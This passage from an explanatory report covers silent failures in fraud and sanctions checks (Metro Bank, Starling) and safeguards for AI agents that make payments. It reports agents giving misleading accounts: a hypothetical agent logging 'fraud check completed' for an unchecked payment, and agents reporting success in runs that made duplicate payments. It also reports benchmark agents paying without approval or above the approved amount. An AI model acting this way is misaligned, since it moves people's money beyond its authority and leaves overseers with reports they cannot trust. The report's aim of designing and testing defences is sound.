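6,000 × 0.998 × £2 = £11,976

Letting the payments through is £2,256 cheaper. Frauds the check would have missed cost the same in both cases, so they don't affect the comparison.

The result is sensitive to the fraud rate and the cost of each hold. If the fraud rate doubles to 0.4%, failing open costs £19,440 and failing closed costs £11,952. The two options cost the same at a rate of about 0.25%, so three more frauds among the 6,000 payments would make failing closed cheaper. Failing closed is also cheaper at the original fraud rate if each hold costs less than £1.62, which is plausible when the delay is a few seconds and nobody notices.

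An outage can raise the fraud rate. KPMG describes a hypothetical attack in which criminals notice that a payment company's checks are down, then submit masses of direct debits through fake and hijacked accounts. A bank that lets payments through unchecked for five minutes can reasonably use its normal fraud rate, but over a weekend it should assume that someone will notice and exploit the outage. Holding payments also does more harm the longer it lasts, because a customer who doesn't mind waiting a minute may be furious after two days.

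### Holding only the large payments

The bank can treat small and large payments differently. Suppose 5,000 of the 6,000 payments are for less than £500 and include eight of the frauds, with an average loss of £150. The other 1,000 are larger and include four frauds, with an average loss of £2,400. The total at risk is the same as before.

| | Let through | Held |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 small payments | £1,080 | £9,984 |
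| 1,000 large payments | £8,640 | £1,992 |
| All 6,000 | £9,720 | £11,976 |

Letting the small payments through and holding the large ones costs £1,080 + £1,992 = £3,072, less than a third of the cost of the cheaper uniform rule. It also delays only one payment in six.

To find the best dividing line, assume that a fraud costs the full amount of the payment, A, and that the fraud rate f is the same for all sizes. The bank should hold a payment when

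0.9 × f × A > (1 − f) × £2

At f = 0.2%, this means holding anything above about £1,109. At 0.4%, the limit falls to about £553, so the bank should lower it as an outage continues.

Criminals who learn the limit will send payments just below it, so the bank also needs a cap on the total that one account can send unchecked. For direct debits, it needs a cap on what one company can collect. A cap on collections might have stopped PayPal's debits long before Monday, although it would have to allow for busy shopping days.

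### What an AI agent adds

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and the agent calls a fraud-scoring tool before each payment. One day the tool returns the status "ok" with an empty score. The agent may take the lack of a warning to mean the payment is safe, send £4,000 and write "fraud check completed, low risk" in the payment record. To anyone who later reviews the record, the payment will appear to have passed its check.

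This is an inference from experiments by Kraishan and by Sethi and colleagues, in which agents often let silent failures pass, rather than a documented case. Neither experiment measured how agents handle missing fraud scores, and a stronger model with clear instructions might well stop and ask.

An old score is harder to catch. Suppose that at 9:55 the tool scores a supplier's account and finds nothing wrong. At 10:00 a thief gets into the supplier's email and sends new bank details, and at 10:05 the agent relies on the earlier score and makes the payment. The score was correct when the tool calculated it, and nothing in it shows that it no longer applies.

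Ordinary software can make both mistakes, but a fixed program handles an empty score the same way each time, so one test shows what it will do. An agent might hold one payment with an empty score and release the next. It also writes its own explanation, and a confident explanation in a payment record is more misleading than a blank field.

An agent might flag a €300 million debit from a shopper's account even without a rule about such debits, whereas the banks' software needed one. But running a language model on many millions of debits would be slow and expensive, and a size limit catches the same debit at almost no cost.

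### A score with an expiry time

The tool should make a missing or outdated score impossible to confuse with a low one. Its result needs more than a number:

| Field | Example | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Status | "scored" or "not checked" | Reading a missing score as a low one |
| Score | 0.0004, present only if the status is "scored" | Default values such as zero |
| Payment | Reference, amount and payee's account | Using one payment's score for another |
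| Scored at | 10:04:58 | Hiding the age of a score |
| Expires at | 10:05:58 | Releasing a payment on an old score |

An unchecked payment must be labeled "not checked" in words rather than given a number such as −1, because a program that releases every payment with a score below 0.0022 would also release a payment scored −1.

The software that sends the payment should read these fields itself. It should treat a payment as checked only if the status is "scored", the expiry time hasn't passed, and the amount and payee match. If any test fails, it should request a new score, and if none arrives in time, it should apply the rule for that payment size. It should also copy the status into the payment record itself, so that the agent can't describe an unchecked payment as checked.

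How long a score should last depends on how quickly the facts behind it can change, as with cached prices. If the software normally sends a payment two seconds after scoring it, a one-minute expiry will rarely force a second check. A payment that waits overnight for a manager's approval needs a new score in the morning. Some events, such as a new password or a change to the payee's bank details, should cancel a score at once. In the supplier example, a one-minute expiry would have forced a new check at 10.05, which could have detected the new account.

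If the bank lets unchecked payments through, the "not checked" label allows the software to find them once the scoring service recovers, score them and try to recall the suspicious ones. Without the label, staff would have to search through payments that all look approved. If the bank in the example recovered a third of the money this way, failing open would cost £6,480 instead of £9,720. At the doubled fraud rate it would cost £12,960, still slightly more than holding everything.

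A filter that still returns low scores but no longer detects anything would pass all of these tests. The bank can spot this by tracking how many payments the filter rejects. In the example, a working filter stops about 11 frauds in every 6,000 payments, and the chance that it would stop none by luck is about 1 in 50,000. At 100 payments a second, an alarm could go off after one minute without rejections. A partial failure would take longer to detect. The alarm would also miss records that the bank never sends to the filter, because the filter would still reject a normal share of the payments it receives.

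## Bank monitoring systems that missed records for years: Metro Bank and Starling

For three years, Metro Bank, a British high-street bank, failed to send some account records to the system that monitored its customers' transactions. Starling, a British app-based bank, checked its customers against only a tiny part of the required sanctions list for more than five years. These systems looked for money laundering and sanctioned people, not payment fraud, but they fail in the same way as fraud checks. When there is no alert, staff assume that nothing is wrong.

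Both cases involved ordinary software, not AI agents. The main evidence comes from the penalty notices of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator that fined both banks in 2024. Both banks settled, which reduced their fines by 30%, and Starling Bank (2024) said it fully accepted the findings.

### How Metro Bank's transactions went missing

Metro switched on its monitoring system on 6 June 2016, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on the bank. A separate database sent the system customer, account and transaction records. The system accepted an account record only if it already had the customer's record, and a transaction record only if it already had the account's.

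The program that prepared these files selected account records by their timestamp. When a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, the record's timestamp was one day after the processing day, but the program looked for a timestamp one day before it. The program therefore left out the account record but still sent the transactions, which the monitoring system rejected because it had no record of the account.

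The system kept rejecting transactions until the account record was updated. Suppose a customer opens an account on Monday, deposits £9,000 in cash that afternoon and sends it abroad on Tuesday. The system would reject both transactions and raise no alert. Metro also couldn't load them later, because the system rejected transactions with past dates.

The fault affected about 166,000 accounts. The wider total in the notice includes transactions that Metro couldn't assign to a single cause:

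| Unmonitored transactions | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by the timestamp fault | 46.7 million | £31.6 billion |
| Caused by the timestamp fault or other bad data | 13.8 million | £19.7 billion |
| Total, June 2016 to December 2020 | 60.5 million | £51.3 billion |

The total was about 6% of all transactions and 7.6% of their value. "Other bad data" includes customer records with a missing postcode or country. The system could reject such a record, then the customer's accounts, then every transaction on them. But the timestamp fault probably caused most of the middle row too. After Metro fixed that fault, rejected transactions fell from 1,352,665 in July 2019 to 438 in August.

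### The staff warnings

The account records went missing without any obvious sign, but the system put rejected transactions in a folder and generated a file giving the reasons for the rejections. Metro had no process for dealing with the rejected accounts and transactions, and it later couldn't identify who had been responsible before 2020 for making sure the data was complete.

The folder also filled with harmless records because Metro was sending its internal bookkeeping entries to the system, which rejected thousands of them a day. This made it hard to tell how many of the rejected records were customers' transactions, and Metro took four and a half years to remove the internal ones.

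Staff raised the problem with a senior member of the financial crime committee in 2017. In January 2018 the committee agreed to a review, but this agreement was left out of the final minutes on the grounds that there was "no context" and nobody had yet substantiated the concern. The committee didn't return to the subject until April 2019.

Less senior staff kept raising the problem. In an April 2018 report, they put the unmonitored share of March's transactions at 10.8%, or 1.6 million. They also warned that nobody compared the source records with those in the monitoring system, so a record that failed to extract "may fail silently", as was happening to the account records. A second committee ranked bad data fourth among its top risks in July 2018, then stopped tracking it in August because the junior employee responsible was moving to another team.

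The estimates varied widely, which can't have helped the committee. A summary for senior staff put the rejected share at about 26%, and in March 2019 an outside firm put it at about 20%. The 10.8% figure included internal entries, and the higher figures probably did too. The committee reasonably wanted better evidence, but the best evidence would have come from the comparison that Metro wasn't making.

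Metro found the timestamp fault on 17 April 2019 while testing an upgrade to its main banking system.

### A partial fix and a fine

The fix of 21 July 2019 got the account records into the system, but for 17 months Metro had no way to confirm that all transactions were arriving. It learned only after December 2020 that at least 99.7% of them were.

Metro also had to apply the monitoring rules to the old transactions from the missing accounts. A coding error left more than 1,400 customers out of this review, so Metro needed a second round to cover them. The reviews ended in March 2022, almost six years after the system went live. They produced 15,108 alerts, 153 reports of suspicious activity to the authorities and 43 notices closing customers' accounts.

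Metro had already filed 1,403 suspicious activity reports about customers in the review, roughly 90% of the eventual total. It had therefore found much of the suspicious activity through other information, though perhaps not the same transactions. The FCA penalised Metro for the risk of money laundering and didn't identify any laundering that succeeded because of the fault. Even so, investigators have little chance of stopping the money when a bank files a report years late.

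The FCA calculated the £16.7 million fine from the bank's revenue, so it isn't an estimate of the damage. The formula gave £318 million, which was 15% of revenue over the period. The regulator considered this disproportionate and reduced it to £23.8 million before the discount.

### Starling and the 39 names

UK banks must not do business with people under financial sanctions. At the time, they checked customers' names against the Consolidated List, which the Treasury's sanctions office maintained, and staff investigated possible matches.

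The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Starling describes a wrong setting, dating from 20 July 2017, that compared customers only with people on the sanctions list who had UK citizenship or residency. They made up 39 of the 3,088 people on the list. As Starling grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023, it failed to check many more people properly.

Starling discovered the setting in an internal review on 30 January 2023, when it found that the system had raised no sanctions alerts for individual customers since 1 July 2022. It corrected the setting within two weeks and rescreened 3.5 million customers, which produced about 48,000 alerts. These were only possible matches, but at least one sanctioned person had opened an account.

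The 39 names were only 1.3% of the list, but the practical gap was probably smaller than that figure suggests, because people with UK links are more likely to want a UK account. Starling had apparently relied on similar reasoning. In March 2021 the FCA told the bank that it was screening only against people with known UK links, contrary to its own policy, and had given little reason for accepting the risk. The fault is hard to see as purely a hidden technical error, because the regulator had described its effect almost two years earlier.

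The review also found that Starling had no record of ever testing the screening system and produced no figures on alert volumes. The bank screened existing customers only once every 14 days and checked payments with a tool designed for checking customers.

The £29 million fine also covered Starling's breach of a September 2021 agreement not to open accounts for high-risk customers until it improved its controls. It opened 54,359 accounts for 49,183 of these customers, including 294 people it had previously removed as customers because of concerns about financial crime. The control meant to keep them out hadn't updated correctly. Nobody had told the engineers who had to change the software about the agreement. The notice doesn't divide the main penalty between the two failings, but the fine includes £959,426 for income from these accounts, with interest.

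Starling's chief executive said in May 2026 that the bank was still in the process of leaving the restrictions, according to PYMNTS's *Starling CEO Departing After 2 Years With Digital Bank* (2026).

### Comparing records with their source

Reconciliation means comparing the records that entered a system with those that should have entered it. From 17 December 2020, Metro's database sent the monitoring system a daily count of each kind of record, and software emailed staff unless

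records sent = records accepted + records rejected

This check finds records lost between the two systems, but it could have missed the timestamp fault. Suppose customers open 1,000 accounts in a day and use 100 of them immediately. The database omits those 100 and sends the other 900 account records, all of which the monitoring system accepts. The database also sends 5,000 transactions. The monitoring system accepts 4,700 and rejects the 300 made on the missing accounts. Both counts balance, although 100 accounts and 300 transactions go unmonitored.

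The comparison has to start with the accounts in the bank's own records, so that it reveals a gap if the bank has 1,000 accounts and the monitoring system has only 900. Metro made this comparison in July 2019 and found about 238,000 accounts missing, including some that customers had never used. A similar check in March 2020 found a gap as small as 125 accounts among 374,593. A limit on the share of rejected transactions would have helped too, once Metro had removed the internal entries.

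A daily comparison from the start would have exposed the fault almost at once, but Metro would still have needed time to repair it. The repair took 95 days from discovery, and the fault lasted 1,140 days in all. At the average rate of about 41,000 missed transactions a day, Metro would have missed 3.9 million transactions in 95 days instead of 46.7 million.

A bank that can't compare everything can trace a sample. If 6% of transactions are missing, the chance that 50 chosen at random include at least one of them is

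1 − 0.94^50 = 95%

The screening software has two inputs, customer records and a list of names, and the bank can reconcile both. Starling's fault was in the list, so comparing customer records wouldn't have exposed it. If the bank had compared the published list with the one in use, it would have found 3,088 names on the first and 39 on the second.

### Planted test cases

A bank can also create a fictional customer who should trigger an alert, then check that the alert appears. If Starling had given a test customer a random name from the list, the chance of picking one of the 3,049 excluded names would have been 98.7%. Testing two random names would have raised the chance of finding the fault to 99.98%. A tester who picked a well-known British name might have seen a normal alert and concluded that everything worked.

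Test records must also follow the same route as real ones. At Metro, a suspicious payment from an old test account would have raised an alert. To find the fault, the tester would have had to open an account and use it on the same day. It makes sense to choose some test cases at random and design others around unusual conditions, such as an account's first day.

The regulator now runs tests of this kind on firms' sanctions screening. In the FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), 90% of the alerts raised for exact names identified the right person or organisation, compared with 75% of those raised for slightly different spellings. Some systems ignored one-word names by default. Others limited name length, and longer names failed without producing an alert.

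A spelling difference led to a £160,000 fine for Bank of Scotland (Ruck, 2026, *OFSI Fines The Bank Of Scotland For Sanctions Breach*). In February 2023, a sanctioned former Russian politician opened an account at Halifax, part of the bank, with a British passport that spelled his name differently from the sanctions list. The system raised no sanctions alert, and the bank processed 24 payments worth more than £77,000. Testing the system with a planted variant of a Russian name could have revealed this weakness, but it wouldn't have prevented a second mistake by staff. When a separate alert for politicians went off, they wrongly concluded that he was no longer on the UK list.

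### Alarms on missing alerts

Starling's rescreening produced 48,000 alerts for 3.5 million customers, or about 14 per 1,000, which gives a rough idea of how many alerts a working system should produce. If 1,000 people a day open accounts, which is less than Starling's average growth, the chance of a day without alerts is about 1 in 900,000, so an alarm could go off after a single day without any.

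An alarm that uses only the system's own history would be much slower. If alerts are spread evenly across the list, 39 names would produce about one alert every six days, and staff would come to regard this as normal. At that rate, a month without alerts would have a probability of about 1 in 180, so the alarm could have gone off by early August 2022, six months before the review. To detect the fault in 2017, Starling would have needed an independent estimate of the normal rate, for example from a bank of similar size.

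The alarm should count all alerts, including false ones, because firms normally go years without finding a sanctioned customer. According to the FCA, 95% of firms that repeatedly screen their customers had found no true match since 2022. Going months without even a false alert is not normal.

The measure also has to allow for growth. In June 2024 the broker Dinosaur Merchant Bank introduced a new trading system but didn't connect it to the software that looks for insider dealing and market manipulation. Over the next four months, trades rose by 45% and alerts fell by 42%, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2026). Alerts per trade therefore fell by 60%. The board's monthly reports gave the number of alerts but not the figures for earlier months, and the firm found the missing connection only after the regulator asked about particular trades.

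The FCA also criticised the broker for not checking whether the software had raised an alert when staff spotted something suspicious themselves. This check takes little work because staff have already found the suspicious activity. Metro could have tried the same with its 1,403 earlier reports. If the monitoring system had no record of a payment that staff had already found suspicious, the bank would have had a specific case to investigate.

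### Which check catches which fault

| Fault | Records sent against received | Comparison with the source | Planted test case | Alarm on alert volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records lost between systems | Yes | Yes | If the test record is among those lost | If the loss is large and sudden |
| Metro's missing accounts | No | Yes | If the tester uses an account on its first day | No |
| Starling's 39 names | No | If it covers the names in use | Yes | Once alerts stop, or earlier with an outside estimate |
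| Dinosaur's unconnected trading system | No | Yes | If the test order goes through the new system | Yes |
| Variant spellings | No | No | If the test includes variants | Unlikely |

The alarm would probably have missed Metro's fault because the fault was there from the first day. The number of alerts never fell, and a shortfall of perhaps 6% would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Comparing records with their source is the best way to find this kind of fault, while planted cases are better for testing what the software does with the records it receives. A bank needs both, and the alarm is an inexpensive way to catch faults that appear later.

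### Why an agent that sorts alerts can't see the gap

Banks have begun to use AI agents to investigate alerts. The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* reports that Starling's agent receives an alert from the monitoring system, investigates it and reaches a decision within 17 seconds. FIS, an American supplier of banking software, sells an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models and works alongside a bank's existing monitoring system. An analyst must confirm each of its decisions to close a case, according to The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks*.

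These agents start work when an alert arrives. If the monitoring system never receives a transaction, there is no alert and the agent has nothing to investigate. For a person on the sanctions list who becomes a customer,

chance of detection = chance of an alert × chance that the agent judges it correctly

If the system screens against 1.3% of the list and every listed person is equally likely to become a customer, a perfect agent detects 1.3% of listed customers. An agent that is right 90% of the time detects about 1.1%, so improving the agent makes little difference until someone repairs the screening.

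Agents in the experiments with truncated results had a similar problem, since they added up half a table without knowing that the rest existed. An agent sorting alerts has even less information because it receives no result for the missing records. A late fraud score is easier to notice because a payment is waiting for it.

Many of Metro's affected customers also had accounts that the system did monitor. If one of those had triggered an alert, an agent that looked at all the customer's accounts could have noticed suspicious transactions on the unmonitored one. It might still not have realised that the system had never checked those transactions, and it would have had no reason to look at customers without alerts.

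Automation could also make a lack of alerts harder to notice. The Paypers' *Nasdaq Verafin expands Agentic AI Workforce for AML and fraud* reports that Nasdaq Verafin's sanctions agent reduces review work by up to 90%, and that the company plans to let agents close false alerts on their own. Staff who expect an almost empty queue may not wonder why it is empty. This is a guess, and Starling's staff failed to notice seven months without alerts even though they had no such agent.

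An agent with access to the bank's source data could compare record counts, but a short program can do this for less money and in the same way every day. The program should send any mismatch to a named person with the authority to stop the feed or order a repair. If the mismatch went into the ordinary alert queue, an agent trained to clear false alarms might close it.

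## Safeguards around tool calls that move money

Comparing record counts reveals missing records but doesn't recover money an agent has already sent, so a business that lets an agent make payments also needs controls on the payments themselves. In 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, published design guidance for agents that covers many of these controls. AWS sells the services it recommends for implementing them, and it supports its advice with reasoning rather than test results. Most of the methods are much older than AI agents, though, and researchers have tested several of them on agents.

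### Timeouts, retries and fallback tools

AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* recommends giving each tool its own time limit and retry rules. One second is plenty for a lookup that normally takes 0.2 seconds, but a payment service may need much longer. If the limit is too short, the software stops waiting for payments that are about to succeed and has no confirmation of whether the money moved.

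After a temporary failure, the software waits and tries again, and the possible wait doubles each time. A common rule is

wait before retry n = a random time between 0 and 2^(n−1) seconds

so three retries add at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 seconds. The growing waits (exponential backoff) give an overloaded service time to recover. The randomness (jitter) keeps callers from all returning at once. If 1,000 agents lose a service at the same moment and each waits exactly four seconds, the service gets 1,000 requests together. With random waits of up to four seconds, it gets about 250 a second.

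The software should retry failed read calls without waiting for the model to decide. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, five of six open models repeated a call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. Only one layer of software should retry, because two layers that each allow three retries can turn a single request into 16.

When retries fail, AWS recommends falling back to a second tool, then a reduced service, then a person. It suggests keeping this order in a shared list of tools so that developers don't have to write it into every agent. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Amazon researchers, provides some support for writing such rules down. The researchers made tools fail in 70 combinations of model and task set, and performance dropped in 69 of them. They then gave a small model a list of substitute tools, rules for retrying and statistics on past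 recoveries. Its success rate rose from 20.1% to 36.9%, still far below the 64.3% it achieved without failures. The test was severe, with up to 40% of calls failing.

A fallback tool helps only if it doesn't share the fault that made the first tool fail. Suppose two price services each fail on 1% of lookups. If they fail independently, both fail on about one lookup in 10,000. If half of each service's failures come from a shared data supplier, both fail on about one in 200.

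Amazon almost never uses fallbacks, according to *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019), an article by one of its engineers. The version that AWS published adds that a bad fallback can take years to cause trouble. B2C2's placeholder price similarly did no harm until the other traders' offers ran out. A shop can reduce the risk by sending a few ordinary lookups to the backup every day, so that it discovers any fault before it needs the backup.

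### The circuit breaker's three states

A circuit breaker sits between the agent and a tool. It is normally *closed*, as in an electrical circuit, which means it passes on every call and counts recent failures, according to Microsoft's *Circuit breaker*. If there are too many failures, it switches to *open* and rejects calls immediately without contacting the tool. After a set time it becomes *half-open* and lets a test call through. The breaker closes if the test succeeds and opens again if it fails, according to AWS's *Circuit breaker*.

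In AWS's example settings, a circuit breaker opens after 50% errors within 60 seconds or five timeouts in a row, then tests the service after 30 seconds. Suppose a refund service goes down for ten minutes while an agent sends it one refund after another, each with a ten-second time limit. Without a breaker, 60 refunds time out. With one, the first five time out, the breaker opens after 50 seconds, and 13 tests fail before the service returns. If the tests are real refunds, 18 refunds have uncertain outcomes. Testing with read calls, which move no money, reduces that to five, but a service can sometimes answer reads while its payments are still broken.

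Agents that use the same tool should share one circuit breaker. If each of 100 agents had its own breaker that tripped after five timeouts, it would take 500 timeouts to stop them all.

A circuit breaker's settings can also block a tool that works. If an agent makes only one call in a minute and it fails, the error rate for that minute is 100%, so the breaker should require a minimum number of calls before it trips. It should also ignore errors that the agent caused, or a few invalid product codes could block every agent from a working price service. While the breaker is open, the software still has to choose between failing open, which lets the transaction proceed without the tool, and failing closed, which holds it. Refunds can usually wait, so they can fail closed.

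AWS calls this kind of cutoff "the single most effective control for helping prevent cascading failure". That may be true for failures that produce errors, but a breaker that only counts errors will not react to a stale price or half a revenue table. For the breaker to respond to bad results like these, the shop has to check the results and count each implausible one as an error.

### When a refund times out

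A refund that times out may still have gone through. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes this as a gap between what the agent receives and what happened on the server.

Suppose a shop's agent issues 10,000 refunds of £80. One percent of them, or 100, time out, and half of those went through. If the software retries all 100, it pays 50 customers twice:

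10,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × £80 = £4,000

If it retries none of them, the other 50 customers are short by the same amount.

The retry may happen without the agent's knowledge, because many programs retry failed requests automatically. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on six simulated services, including billing and email, and recorded what every call did. With four of the models, every action happened exactly once in 72% of faulty runs, and hidden retries cut that to 50%.

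It is safer to check whether a payment went through before retrying it. Mansoor and colleagues wrapped the tool in a program that looks for the payment after a timeout. The program stops if it finds the payment, retries if it confirms that the payment didn't happen, and waits and looks again if the answer is unclear. The strongest models in Li's tests usually checked on their own. When a timed-out request had already gone through, they duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs.

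But when the first request was still in progress, the same models duplicated it in 56% of runs. They checked for the payment, found none because it hadn't gone through yet, and sent another. Both payments then went through. Suppose 10 of the shop's 50 successful refunds reach the customer several minutes after the timeout. Checking immediately after the timeout prevents 40 duplicate refunds, but the shop still loses £800 on the other 10.

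Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem unless the service has a known maximum delay. Until a late payment goes through, it looks the same as one that never happened, so an agent that eventually retries payments that never happened will also retry late ones. When requests took 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes.

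### How an idempotency key prevents the second payment

Suppose the shop's software labels a refund "refund-R1047", after the number of the customer's return, and sends this label with every attempt. The payment service stores the label with the result. If another request arrives with the same label, the service returns the stored result and pays nothing more. The 50 customers who already have their money don't get it twice, and the other 50 get paid. Late requests are harmless too, because only the first request to reach the service moves money.

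If the agent creates a new key for each retry, the service treats every retry as a new refund, and the shop still loses the £4,000. In Li's tests, agents resent requests with their original keys 432 times and caused no duplicates. Both times an agent changed the key, once by adding something like "-retry1", the action happened twice. When agents added a key only on the retry, 68% of 56 cases led to duplicates. The software must therefore create the key before the first attempt.

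Whether the key prevents duplicates also depends on what goes into it. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends a hash, a short code made from the job's ID, the type of task and the content of the request. The same inputs always give the same code. Mansoor and colleagues instead combine the agent's ID, the action, its content and the current time period. If each period lasts ten minutes and retries come one minute after the first call, about 10% of retries fall into the next period and get a new key. In the refund example, that would cause five duplicates and cost £400.

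But without the time, two genuine £80 refunds to one customer could get the same key, and the service would pay only the first. AWS's job ID separates them, but an agent that restarts might get a new job ID, and an agent that rewords the reason for a refund changes the request's content. The return number avoids these problems as long as each return leads to only one refund.

The model shouldn't choose the key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) told models that they could safely retry with the original key, then showed them a second, invalid one. When the second key was labelled "Alternative key string", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions. When it was labelled "Candidate recovery key", the model reused the correct key in only 10, retried with the wrong one in 11, and waited or gave up in the other 19. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 always chose correctly, but software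 can attach the right key whichever model the shop uses.

Li also tested having every service accept keys, which reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. When software attached the keys, everything happened exactly once in 99% of runs. The keys also helped when the network delivered a request twice without producing an error. An agent can't respond to this kind of duplicate because it receives an ordinary confirmation, so the first request must already carry a key.

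An idempotency key prevents duplicate payments only within the service that stores it, and only for as long as the service keeps it. If a refund times out at one payment company and the fallback tool sends it through another, the second company has no record of the key and may issue the refund again. The software should confirm whether the first refund went through before switching companies.

The shop can't rely on the agent's own report to reveal the problem either. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with duplicates. The shop needs to compare the payment company's list of refunds with its own list of returns.

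### Valid calls that add up to the wrong amount

All these safeguards respond to failed or repeated calls. But *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) shows how agents can lose money even when every tool works. Its test has 50 tasks at two simulated banks. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol each tried every task eight times.

In one task, the agent had to credit a customer for two returns after deducting processing fees of $137.80 and $206.40. In 27 of 32 attempts, the customer paid the fees twice. Typically, the agent credited $8,669.18 and $6,272.91, amounts that already excluded the fees, and then charged the fees to the account separately:

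| | Correct method | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for return A | $8,806.98 | $8,669.18 |
| Credit for return B | $6,479.31 | $6,272.91 |
| Separate charge for fees | −$344.20 | −$344.20 |
| Customer receives | $14,942.09 | $14,597.89 |

All four models made this mistake in at least five of their eight attempts. In four attempts, Grok also overlooked an earlier refund of $928.64, so the customer ended up with too much despite paying the fees twice.

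The usual safeguards wouldn't have stopped any of this. No call timed out or returned an error, so nothing would have triggered a retry or opened a circuit breaker. The credits and charges were different actions, so each would have had its own idempotency key. Each amount was plausible by itself, and the error appeared only in the total.

The bank therefore needs a check that compares the total of all credits and charges for the returns with the amount due. Ordinary code should calculate the amount due from the original records, because an agent that misunderstands the fees might repeat the mistake in its own check. The total must also include entries from earlier sessions, or the check would miss the $928.64 refund. Ideally, the agent would submit all the entries together, and the software would post either all of them or none.

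In another task, agents had to divide $40,000 among three partners. In all eight of Gemini's attempts and seven of Grok's, the agent paid out exactly $40,000 but gave one partner $165 too much and the other two too little. Checking the total would miss this error, so a check on this task has to compare each partner's payment with that partner's share.

### Approval before payment

Some Bank-World tasks required the agent to get approval for a particular payment. Rupawalla audited nine of these tasks and found violations in 41 of the 255 attempts in which the agent went ahead with an action. In 31 the agent acted without approval, in five it paid more than the approved amount, and in five it paid $20.47 less. Grok committed none of them. In one attempt, Gemini transferred $51,800 after reading that its revised request was still pending, when it had approval for only $43,650.

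The payment software should look up the approval record itself and reject a payment unless the amount and recipient match. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends letting fixed rules decide which actions need approval, because misleading text could persuade a language model that a risky action is safe. If nobody responds in time, the software should normally block the action.

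AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* describes three levels of oversight, set by an action's impact and how easily someone can reverse it. The agent acts alone at the lowest level, notifies someone at the next and asks first at the highest. To set the limit for asking first, a shop can compare the cost of a review with the loss it prevents. If a wrong payment loses its full amount, a review is worthwhile when

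share of payments that are wrong × share of errors the reviewer catches × amount > cost of the review

Suppose 0.5% of payments are wrong, reviewers catch 80% of the errors, and each review costs £2. Reviews then save more than they cost, on average, for payments above £500. If reviewers approve almost everything by habit and catch only 20% of the errors, that threshold rises to £2,000.

Reviewers could realistically start approving payments out of habit, because at this error rate only one payment in 200 is wrong. AWS warns that sending every action to a person leads to "rubber-stamp approvals". Raising the limit reduces the reviewers' workload. The shop can also plant a few wrong payments to measure how many errors reviewers catch, much as a bank tests its sanctions screening with fictional customers.

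Reviewers also need to see the combined effect. A reviewer who receives the credits and the fee charge as separate requests could reasonably approve each one, but a single request showing $14,942.09 due and $14,597.89 about to go out makes the error obvious. The approval limit should likewise apply to each customer's total.

A safeguard can also make an agent less likely to ask for help. In one of Li's tests, agents got a message from the software that it would check before repeating any uncertain action. With that message, when requests were still in progress, GPT-6 Sol asked a person in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. Software that checks payments should not give agents more assurance than its checks can support.

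### Actions that reverse earlier ones

If a wrong payment goes through, the agent can sometimes correct it with another call, known as a compensating action. In the fee example, a credit of $344.20 would fix the customer's balance.

The software can prepare for a task failing partway through by recording, with each write call, the call that would undo it. Suppose an agent handles a return by crediting the customer £80, adding the item to stock and sending a confirmation email. If the second step fails because the parcel never arrived, the software reverses the £80 credit and doesn't send the email. If it had several steps to undo, it would start with the latest. The reversal is also a write call that can time out, so it needs its own idempotency key. Otherwise, a retry could take the £80 from the customer twice.

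Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions as irreversible, along with deleting data and sending messages. This is a sensible default but too broad, since a bank can correct an entry in its own accounts and customers can reclaim direct debits. A reversal may still come too late to prevent harm, and Li counts a double charge as a failure even if the agent later refunds it.

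Irreversible steps are best left until last, after the software has checked the rest. A shop could also hold each refund for an hour to check the totals before the money leaves. An hour's delay matters little for a refund to a bank card, which usually takes days to arrive, but it would defeat the purpose of an instant payment.

### Testing the safeguards before release

A shop can test its retries and checks with fault injection. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) first runs an agent normally and records what each tool returns. It then reruns the agent with the recorded results, but puts a fault in one of them. If the agent fails, the developer adds a fix and repeats the run with the same fault.

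The 12 types of fault include timeouts, out-of-date values and hidden malicious instructions, with ten scenarios for each. The five agents passed between 77 and 105 of the 120 scenarios. They did worst when the data was faulty but gave no visible sign of it. The best agent passed only 29 of those 40 scenarios, compared with 39 of the 40 in which tools failed visibly. The models, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, were well behind the best models of late 2026.

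Mazumder and Lia then added automatic retries to the weakest agent, which used a Llama model:

| Fault | Passed without retries, of 10 | Passed with retries, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 |
| Server error | 5 | 10 |
| Permission denied | 3 | 10 |
| Out-of-date value | 4 | 3 |
| Conflicting values | 6 | 7 |
| Answer to a different question | 3 | 2 |
| Empty result | 1 | 2 |

Retries fixed the visible errors but did almost nothing for bad data. The result for denied permissions makes retries look more effective than they are, because AgentCheck changes only one response, so the denial disappears on a retry.

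Safeguards can also interfere with each other. When Mazumder and Lia combined retries with their other fixes, the agent passed only six of the ten timeout scenarios. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason to test all the safeguards together. Payment tests also need a copy of the system with no real money in it, because the first run carries out real calls, and later runs can too if the agent takes a different path.

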